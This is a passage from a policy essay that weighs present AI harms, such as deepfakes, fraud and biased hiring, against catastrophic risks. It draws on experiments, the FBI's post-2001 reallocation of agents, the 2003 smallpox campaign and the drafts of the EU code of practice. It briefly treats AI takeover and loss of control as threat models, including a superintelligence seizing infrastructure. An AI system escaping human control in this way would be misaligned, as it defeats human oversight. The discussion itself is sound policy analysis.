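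Suppose a new rule halves a harm that happens 1,000 times a year. The count drops to about 500, a much larger fall than chance variation of 30 or so cases could explain. Suppose another rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe rises only from about 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so after ten such years officials would have almost no idea whether the rule had done anything. They could keep a useless rule for decades or repeal a good one.

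The evidence that familiar harms have occurred is firmer than the evidence about what caused them. Nobody disputes that Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died, but no court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to either death. A government that acts on these cases is also acting before the evidence is complete.

Advocates of putting novel threats first reply that equally good evidence about a catastrophe would come only once it had happened. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives a good example, although it appeared in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that rejects the warnings of extinction. In 2019, before COVID-19, a report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 per cent of the world's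 economy. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year.

Preparing for pandemics would cost between $8 billion and $16 billion a year for eight billion people. A pandemic that cost five per cent of the world economy would have meant a loss of about $4.4 trillion at the time. If preparation could prevent the whole loss, it would pay for itself even if such a pandemic came only once in 275 to 550 years, without counting the lives saved. Governments mostly did not pay for it. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments never implemented most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is because voters reward spending on relief more than spending on preparation.

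The pandemic example also shows that a government can have good evidence before a disaster happens. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and epidemiologists had studied later outbreaks and the measures used against them. Some of this knowledge applies to a pathogen designed with AI, because hospitals and vaccine factories would face much the same task, but very little applies to an AI system that escapes human control. The second premise is therefore a reason to distinguish between novel threats by the quality of the evidence, but a poor reason to neglect them all.

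Narayanan and Kapoor make roughly this distinction. They accept expected-loss calculations for biological risk but not for extinction by AI, and they think AI amplifies dangers that governments already neglect. On their view, much of Frazier's biodefence programme could be worth funding, but more as public health than as AI policy.

### What a government owes to people already being injured

Bender and Hanna end their essay by asking policymakers to keep their focus on the people AI hurts. They mention the poor and the Black and Indigenous families whom the police watch more closely. Such people have little say over the systems that affect them. For example, a tenant cannot inspect the software that screens her, and a schoolgirl cannot stop a classmate from uploading her photograph to an app.

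Victims of AI-enabled fraud fit this description less well. Among all victims of online crime who gave the FBI their age, people over 60 lost the most in 2025, a total of $7.7 billion. Their average loss was about $38,000, compared with $5,000 for people in their twenties. Older people may be easier to deceive, but they also have more savings to steal, and someone with $38,000 to lose is not among the poorest.

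The premise is strongest when the government itself does the harm. If police arrest the wrong man because a face-recognition system matched his photograph, the state has injured him, and most people think the duty to stop injuring someone is stricter than the duty to protect him from others. The premise is also strong when a legislature has already promised protection. A government that passes a law against discriminatory hiring and then moves its investigators elsewhere lets down the people it told to rely on that law.

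But people who would die in a future catastrophe also have claims. An injury is no less serious because it happens later, and a pandemic would probably kill many of the same poor and elderly people this argument aims to protect. Even when the harm is familiar, a new law mostly protects future victims. A law that bans "undressing" apps from next year does nothing for a girl whose picture went round her school last month. Like a vaccine stockpile, it helps people whom nobody can yet identify.

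The distinction between present and future victims therefore matters most for remedies. The girl in this example has a claim to have the picture taken down and to be compensated, and no victim of a future pandemic has a competing claim of that kind. But she has no special claim on the money for preventing next year's cases, and that work has to compete with other prevention for funding.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people must be able to justify a policy to each person separately, so a million small complaints do not add up to one large complaint. On this view, the size of a catastrophe counts for much less, which gives familiar harms more relative weight. Whether they outweigh the catastrophe depends on how one treats risk.

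Some followers of this approach, including Johann Frick, discount each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to her. In the countries where UNICEF found a rate of 1 in 25, a child who uses the internet has about a 4 per cent chance each year that someone will turn her picture into a sexual deepfake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2030, her yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 1.6 in 100,000 if AI progress is slow and 20 in 100,000 if it is rapid. If both dangers are equally easy to reduce, her complaint about deepfakes is stronger as long as the image would be more than 1/2,500th as bad for her as dying, or 1/200th if progress is rapid.

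Other philosophers compare the complaints that people would have after the harm had happened. On that comparison, someone who dies has a far stronger complaint than someone who is humiliated, so protection against catastrophe would come first. Scanlon's approach therefore gives those who would put familiar harms first an argument only if they can defend discounting complaints by the probability of harm.

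### How ordinary harms could add up to a collapse

So far the argument has treated familiar harms and catastrophe as competing for attention. The fourth premise is that catastrophe should have priority, but that familiar harms can lead to it. Boudreaux made this point briefly at RAND, and Kasirzadeh (2024) develops it into a theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over factories and power plants to pursue a trivial goal. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience over time, until some event triggers an unrecoverable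 collapse. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns about AI differed from those of the ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, the two sets of concerns are connected.

She illustrates the theory with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets that were already unstable crash, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because the public no longer believes official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

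A small model with made-up numbers shows how the mechanism works. Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of damage before its institutions fail. Each year AI adds some damage, and courts, journalists and voters repair a fixed share of the total. If AI adds 4 units a year and society repairs a tenth of the total, the damage settles at 40 units, where yearly repairs equal yearly additions. A shock of 30 units would then raise the damage to 70, which is still below the limit.

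| Damage added each year | Share repaired each year | Level at which damage settles | Level after the shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 40 | 70 | Survives |
| 6 | 10% | 60 | 90 | Survives |
| 8 | 10% | 80 | 110 | Collapses |
| 8 | 20% | 40 | 70 | Survives |

In the model, familiar harms can persist indefinitely without causing collapse, because repair eventually offsets the damage. They become dangerous when new damage comes fast enough that an otherwise survivable shock pushes the total over the limit. A government could prevent this by reducing the harms, speeding up repair or softening the shock. Hardening the power grid, one of Frazier's own proposals, would soften the shock.

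Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity survived and recovered when past civilisations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread quickly, but trade and schooling resumed, so it is at best mixed evidence for an irreversible collapse.

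Kasirzadeh also considers whether the theory is too complex to be useful, since nobody may be able to track the interactions among many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring, with early warning signals for critical thresholds. Researchers would then know what to look for, but nobody yet knows where the thresholds are or how quickly institutions repair themselves. She leaves estimating the thresholds to other work and calls for simulations to test her hypothesis.

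Her scenario also needs many things to go wrong together. If five developments each had an independent 50 per cent chance, all five would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. In her account they are not independent, because economic distress feeds distrust and distrust weakens the response to attacks, so the figure would be higher. How much higher depends on how strong those links are.

Even if the theory is correct, it supports only part of the case for familiar harms. Kasirzadeh grants that not all social risks have existential implications. Mass impersonation and propaganda seem likely candidates because they undermine the trust on which many institutions depend. A biased hiring tool is unjust to the people it excludes, but its connection to civilisational collapse is much more remote, so the case against it has to rest on the earlier premises. Several parts of the scenario are also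 not familiar harms. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and the attack that finally brings down the power grids is close to what Frazier calls a breach.

### Whether talk of disaster suits the companies

Many critics add that the fear of catastrophe benefits the companies that spread it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful the product is, and Jacobin blames such exaggeration for encouraging the use of AI in war and health care before it is ready. A company might also hope that fear leads to rules that burden its rivals or shield it from lawsuits. Breakthrough Journal mentions a suspicion that the leading developers want to slow down because their race has become too expensive.

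People who oppose regulation make the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. After the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump called the prediction of an AI takeover a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Critics on the left conclude that governments should regulate present harms more strictly, and Sacks and Trump conclude that they should regulate less, but the accusation alone supports neither conclusion.

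In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill against catastrophic harm (Fortune, 2024). It argued that AI regulation belonged to the federal government and that the bill would make companies leave the state. Several members of Congress also wrote against the bill, partly because they thought it neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination, deepfakes and job displacement. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, calls their argument "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In this case, the argument for putting familiar harms first helped AI companies defeat a bill on novel threats.

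Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reports that developers and industry groups also opposed the frontier bills that followed in California and New York, although Anthropic endorsed California's. A trade association called that bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome". In June 2026 a federal draft that covered catastrophic risk drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July its sponsors introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that only wanted to distract people from the harms of hiring software would have little reason to invite such a power.

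The best evidence for the critics comes from Illinois, where Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would largely protect developers, including OpenAI itself, from liability for extreme events if they met certain conditions. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposes punitive damages for near misses, called the conditions "very weak" and the approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A rival bill, SB 3261, would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Fortune notes that SB 3444 had no provisions on children's safety.

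Companies have influenced laws on familiar harms in much the same way. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found closely similar chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. They followed an Oregon law that requires protections against suicide and extra safeguards for minors, but with important changes. Five of the six exempted chatbots inside another service, and this exemption could cover popular Google and Meta products. The most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce the law, so an injured child's family could not sue under it. Google spoke in favour of the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. In September, McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies were seeking safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

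Some companies would prefer no state laws on either kind of danger. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, a lobbying group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Microsoft and Anthropic, by contrast, had not mentioned overriding state laws in their policy submissions. Because most state AI laws concern familiar harms, the moratorium would have blocked far more protection against those harms than against catastrophe.

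The record therefore doesn't support the claim that companies generally prefer rules about disasters. They try to shape whatever legislation affects them, and they often disagree with one another. It is also doubtful that frontier laws protect large companies from small rivals, because California's law places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither Anthropic's support for California's law nor other companies' opposition to it shows how strong the law is.

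Motives matter even less to whether the danger is real. AI as Normal Technology points out that most people treat the warnings as either true or insincere, when they could be sincere and mistaken. A company could also give a correct warning for selfish reasons. A legislator can learn more by checking who may sue under a bill, which products it exempts and whether the attorney general has the staff to enforce it. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says that in many states the attorney general often has to ask for money.

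## What is lost when attention moves

It is an open question whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other, and the answer may differ for public concern, legislative time and agency staff. People on both sides of the dispute usually assume that it does, and the same assumption is built into the budget model used earlier, which fixes the total at 100 units. But a real government can hire more people or move them from work unrelated to AI. Some work also addresses both kinds of risk, as Tokson and his co-authors pointed out about red-teaming.

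### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about the harms AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in 2024, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

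Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, on a scale of 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were mixing up likelihood and severity. In the second experiment, participants rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both on a scale of 1 to 10. The third experiment used all three questions.

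The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The adjusted P value is the probability of an effect at least that large arising by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
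| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harm is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact on a ten-point scale. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The 95 per cent range for the third experiment, calculated from the reported figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two estimates, which is perhaps because the second experiment included Britons and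 asked each person about only one immediate risk. The effect on perceived impact is therefore uncertain, but even a fall of 0.42 points would leave most of the concern in place. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument, but when the paper appeared he said he had been wrong. He added that AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's policy work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

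People in the experiments read five headlines only once, so years of news coverage might have a different effect. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in her paper's title. She says there that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

A more basic problem is that a survey respondent can give every risk a nine out of ten, while an agency with 50 investigators must divide them among the risks. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less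 visible. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, for example, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said this was because other forums were better suited to bias and misinformation.

Officials also have more freedom to set such agendas when voters aren't paying attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public cares little about. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use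 these everyday worries to build support for rules against AI risks in general, including catastrophic ones. If that worked, attention to familiar harms would increase attention to novel threats. However, some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and their surveys predate the alarm of September 2026.

### Legislative time

The evidence on legislatures is thinner, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on one. The time a bill takes seems to depend more on how hard people fight over it than on the kind of risk it addresses. The Take It Down Act, the federal law on intimate images, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2. A bill with so little opposition leaves plenty of time for others. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed its frontier law, its law on companion chatbots and AB 316, although we don't know what else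 it might have passed if it hadn't worked on the frontier law.

Competition for lawmakers' time is more plausible when a law is large and disputed. When negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament settled the AI Act over three days in December 2023, general-purpose models were among the hardest points. Time spent on those models could not go to hiring software or credit scoring, but the Commission had proposed rules for such high-risk uses in 2021, and they stayed in the act. Where a legislature meets only every other year, as in Texas, a long fight over one AI bill could easily delay another by two years. In Congress, much of the time spent on AI in 2025 went to preemption, which is a dispute over who may regulate rather than which risk comes first.

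### When the FBI moved agents to terrorism

The clearest measurements of a government moving staff to a new threat come from outside AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI made counterterrorism its top priority. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005) compares the bureau's work in fiscal years 2000 and 2004. The FBI assigned 1,013 more field agents to terrorism and 875 fewer to crime, so most of the increase in terrorism staffing came at the expense of crime work.

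| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents actually working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal cases opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Financial crime cases opened | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Agents on frauds against financial institutions of under $100,000 | 111 | 20 | −82% |
| Criminal matters referred to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |

The bureau had planned a much smaller shift. It formally moved 1,143 positions away from traditional crime, such as drugs, violence and fraud, but the number of agents working on such crime fell by 2,190. FBI officials said this was mainly because field offices had orders to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed. Such an order sets no limit on how much the new priority can take. Even public corruption, the bureau's highest priority outside terrorism, lost agents. A government that promised novel AI threats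 a "vast preponderance" of its attention, as Frazier recommends, could also shift more than it planned unless it set a minimum for everything else.

Other agencies filled some of the gap. The FBI referred 1,593 fewer drug matters to prosecutors in 2004 than in 2000. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms agency together referred 558 more, making up about a third of the loss. Hardly anyone took over the small frauds against banks. State and local police reported little effect on their own work. Of those who answered a question about white-collar crime, 9 per cent said the change had harmed their investigations and 11 per cent said it had helped. But a police force that never took on the abandoned cases would also report no effect, so these answers are weak evidence that the cases were being handled. In interviews, several local officials said that many of these frauds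 were going unaddressed.

How much the public lost is uncertain, because the number of cases doesn't show how many victims there were. The bureau mainly dropped small fraud cases and put more agents on corporate fraud, its top priority in financial crime. This is roughly in line with the budget model, under which the cases that do the least good should be dropped first. The 45 per cent fall in cases therefore probably overstates the loss. But victims of small frauds were left with less protection, and they are the people cheap AI fraud would affect most.

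AI differs from this case in two ways. First, its specialists are harder to reassign. An FBI agent can investigate a bank fraud or a terrorist cell, but a biologist who tests models for knowledge of pathogens can't easily take over a discrimination case. Competition is most likely for the few people who understand AI systems well enough to do both kinds of work, such as engineers at a standards agency or the technologists who advise consumer-protection lawyers. It is also likely when both kinds of work depend on one general budget. Second, the bureau moved its agents after terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people, so its leaders were not acting on a forecast.

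### The smallpox campaign of 2003

The American smallpox vaccination programme is closer to Frazier's proposals, because it prepared for a biological attack that had not happened. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer the vaccine to health workers who might have to respond to an attack. The target was about 500,000 people in 30 days, followed by up to 10 million more. Many health workers worried about side effects and who would compensate them for injuries. After ten weeks, the programme had vaccinated 31,297 people, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an audit for Congress. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) puts the total at 39,579 by the end of July 2004, about 8 per cent of the first target.

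The programme took staff and money from local health departments before the federal government paid for it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 a person. Associations of state and local health officials, who also counted planning, training and follow-up, estimated averages of $265 and $204. Vaccinating 500,000 people would cost $6.5 million by the CDC's estimate and at least $102 million by the associations'. The government offered states an extra $100 million in May 2003, when only a few hundred people a week were volunteering. One local official later told Congress that the money had come too late for her agency, which had already cut other commitments.

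Government Executive's *The Smallpox Shuffle* (2004) reports that Arlington County, Virginia, reduced school health programmes, staffing at family planning clinics, and home visits to at-risk babies and pregnant women to try to meet the deadline. GAO reports that, in a survey by the local officials' association, about 53 per cent of agencies said they had diverted resources from other public health services, such as childhood immunisation, to smallpox and other bioterrorism work.

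*Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003) reports that, in the same survey, 79 per cent of the 539 agencies that answered the question said smallpox work had also harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. They were worried about anthrax, ricin and dirty bombs. A government that concentrates on one frightening scenario can therefore be less prepared for other novel threats. This is a reason to prefer the general parts of Frazier's biodefence programme, such as spare capacity to make vaccines, to a defence against a single pathogen.

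A third of the agencies said that planning for bioterrorism and other emergencies had also helped their ordinary work, mostly by improving relationships with local partners. In May and June 2003, monkeypox, a disease that resembles smallpox, spread from pet prairie dogs to people in six states. Trained vaccinators and smallpox vaccine, which also protects against monkeypox, were already available. Even so, 13 days passed before anyone alerted the CDC. The Center for Studying Health System Change's *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* draws on visits to 12 communities and describes early improvements in public health systems, with only modest diversion of staff. Concern about diversion grew as the smallpox programme continued.

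This evidence is weaker than the FBI's because the agencies reported on themselves while their association was asking for federal money. Nobody seems to have measured how many children missed a vaccination or fell ill as a result. Still, the survey shows how a new priority can displace old work without anyone deciding it matters less. The federal government set an urgent deadline, and local agencies had to find the nurses to meet it. An AI law could have the same effect if it gave an attorney general's office new duties over frontier developers but no new lawyers.

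### Stricter rules for newer risks

Some losses would occur even if a government had unlimited staff. The lawyer Peter Huber described one of them in *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (Virginia Law Review, 1983). He observed that under American law, an agency usually has to show that an existing product or plant is dangerous before it can set a standard. The maker of something new, such as a drug or a pesticide, has to show that it is safe before selling it, which is a much heavier burden. If the new product would have replaced an older and more dangerous one, Huber argued, the strict treatment protects the more dangerous one from competition.

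Suppose an old product kills ten of every million users a year, and a new one would kill two. If screening delays the new product by three years and everyone would otherwise have switched at once, the delay leads to 24 more deaths per million users. Screening may still be worthwhile, because it also stops new products that would have been worse than the old one. But officials will see the deaths a bad new product causes far more easily than the deaths a delayed one would have prevented.

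The Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new power stations than for existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old coal plants running. The closest parallel in AI is a system that replaces fallible people. If a driverless car crashes less often than human drivers, each year of extra testing leaves more people in cars that humans drive.

Huber's argument works less well against Frazier's main example, because helping an amateur work with a pathogen does not replace an older, worse danger. It might still apply to whole models, because if the law makes new releases expensive, users may stay with older models that have weaker safeguards. Whether that is worse depends on the risk, since an older model may be easier to misuse for a scam but is probably less able to help someone grow a virus.

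The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses mostly do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company can therefore keep selling a biased old hiring tool, while a competitor with a fairer new one has to pay for compliance. Postponing the start date lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

### From "safety" to "security" in Britain and America

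Two government institutes have openly changed which AI risks they work on. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute had done some work on bias, including a test of bias in a language model's career advice that it published in early 2024.

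The same announcement also created a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute therefore dropped one familiar harm and gave more attention to two others, so this is not simply a case of novel threats crowding out a familiar harm. It is also unclear how much work on bias the country lost, because Britain's data protection and equality regulators still cover discrimination by software, although they lack the institute's access to unreleased models.

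The American change followed a few months later. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". They also left out work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, which would have helped against deepfakes. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He said the new centre would study "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

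The administration objected to work on bias itself. Its order to the EEOC to stop using disparate impact, for example, had nothing to do with bioweapons. The government also removed the word "safety", which it would have had no reason to do if catastrophic risk had simply crowded out fairness. The administration would probably have ended the fairness work even if nobody had worried about a pathogen designed with AI. The shift in Britain may also have been partly political, since it came three days after Vice President Vance criticised AI safety policy at a summit in Paris, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

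### Why Europe postponed its rules for high-risk uses

The European case fits the pattern of crowding out better, at least in its timing. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which include the act's provisions on the most dangerous ones, were not delayed. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Job applicants will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law for 16 months longer than planned, while the Commission can already act against developers of frontier models.

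The main official reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards for high-risk systems, which the Commission had requested in 2023. Many governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Developers of general-purpose models could instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year. The code was finished faster partly because it is easier to write one code for a few large developers than standards that must suit a hospital, a bank and a school.

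Industry experts and other volunteers on standards committees were writing the technical standards, while the Commission's AI Office organised the code. Moving the AI Office's staff off the code would therefore have done little to speed up the committees. The Commission might have put more pressure on them if frontier models had not taken up so much of its time, but that is a guess. Enforcement is also divided, as national authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses and the Commission enforces those on general-purpose models.

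Lobbying is the other explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The EU delayed only the high-risk rules. Timing could explain the difference, because the rules on general-purpose models were due to start a month after the letter, when the code was almost ready, while the Commission had more than a year to change the date for the high-risk rules. A defender of the crowding-out theory could say the difference reveals the EU's priorities, but the amending law's ban on intimate deepfakes is hard to explain if concern about catastrophe had left no attention for familiar harms.

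When two trends share a cause, it can look as if one caused the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the claim that talk of extinction creates hype, which then distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success brought both investment in AI and fear of it. Similarly, a government that wants faster growth may cut rules on businesses that use AI while keeping a small security programme, without moving resources from one to the other.

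A better test would track staff and money, as the Inspector General did at the FBI. It would compare the hours staff spent on each risk before and after a change in priorities, check whether the total budget had grown, and look for dropped cases that nobody else took over. No such audit is known for the British institute, its American counterpart or the EU's AI Office.

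## How laws and risk registers draw the line

Several governments have written rules for deciding which risks get special treatment, but few of these rules depend directly on whether a threat is new. The European Union comes closest to Frazier's principle because it ties its strictest duties for general-purpose models to the abilities of the most advanced ones. American states sort risks mainly by the size of the possible harm. Two older methods from outside AI law, one British and one American, compare very different kinds of danger.

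### "Specific to" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 3(65), which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on a model. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

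People read "specific to" in two ways. On the narrow reading, a risk counts only if it comes from a capability that frontier models have and weaker ones lack. On the broad reading, a risk also counts if it comes from the wide use of a very capable model. Suppose thousands of firms build recruitment tools on one model, and the model marks down applicants with foreign names. An older model would do the same, so the narrow reading excludes this bias, even if a million people miss out on an interview because of it. The broad reading includes it because so many firms use the model.

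The EU AI Act offers some support for focusing on either novel capability threats or familiar harms. *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory preamble, describes systemic risk as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach, and gives the spread of discriminatory content as an example. But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities, words that would add very little if reach were enough.

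The narrow reading also runs into the problem of the moving baseline, because the act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day. Once cheap models can do something dangerous, the danger is no longer specific to the frontier, even though many more people can now cause it. Help with a known pathogen could therefore drop out of the definition just as it became most widely available.

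### How discrimination moved between the drafts

The definition is too abstract for a company to apply on its own, so the independent experts who wrote the voluntary code of practice had to specify which risks it covered. They published a first draft on 14 November 2024, according to MLex's *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission* (2024). The draft listed six compulsory risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. It also described eight attributes of a risk, including whether it was "precedented" or "unprecedented". The experts dropped this plain test of novelty from the second draft.

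The second draft kept discrimination on the compulsory list and gave the example of widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), made its inclusion optional.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Sexual images of children, or of anyone without consent |
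|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Compulsory | Open question |
| Second draft | The same, with automated AI research moved under loss of human oversight | Compulsory | On a second list that developers had to consider |
| Third draft | Cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Optional | Optional |
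| Final code | The same four | An example that developers draw on when listing possible risks | The same |

*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) criticizes the practical effects of this change, using DeepSeek's R1 model as its main example. Even if the Commission had designated R1 as a systemic-risk model, the company could have followed the third draft without addressing harmful bias at all. Outside assessors would not have caught the omission either, because the draft required them to examine only the risks the developer had chosen.

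*Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation and other groups, responds to three arguments for the change. One was that companies could comply more easily if the code resembled the safety frameworks they already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. This is a good reply because companies wrote most of the frameworks for catastrophic risks, so the frameworks are poor evidence about which other risks matter.

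Another reason was that other laws dealt with these harms better. The third draft's authors named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems (the finished products, as opposed to the models inside them), data protection law and two laws on large technology platforms. In effect they were applying a legal-gap test and finding no gap. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, went through the laws one by one:

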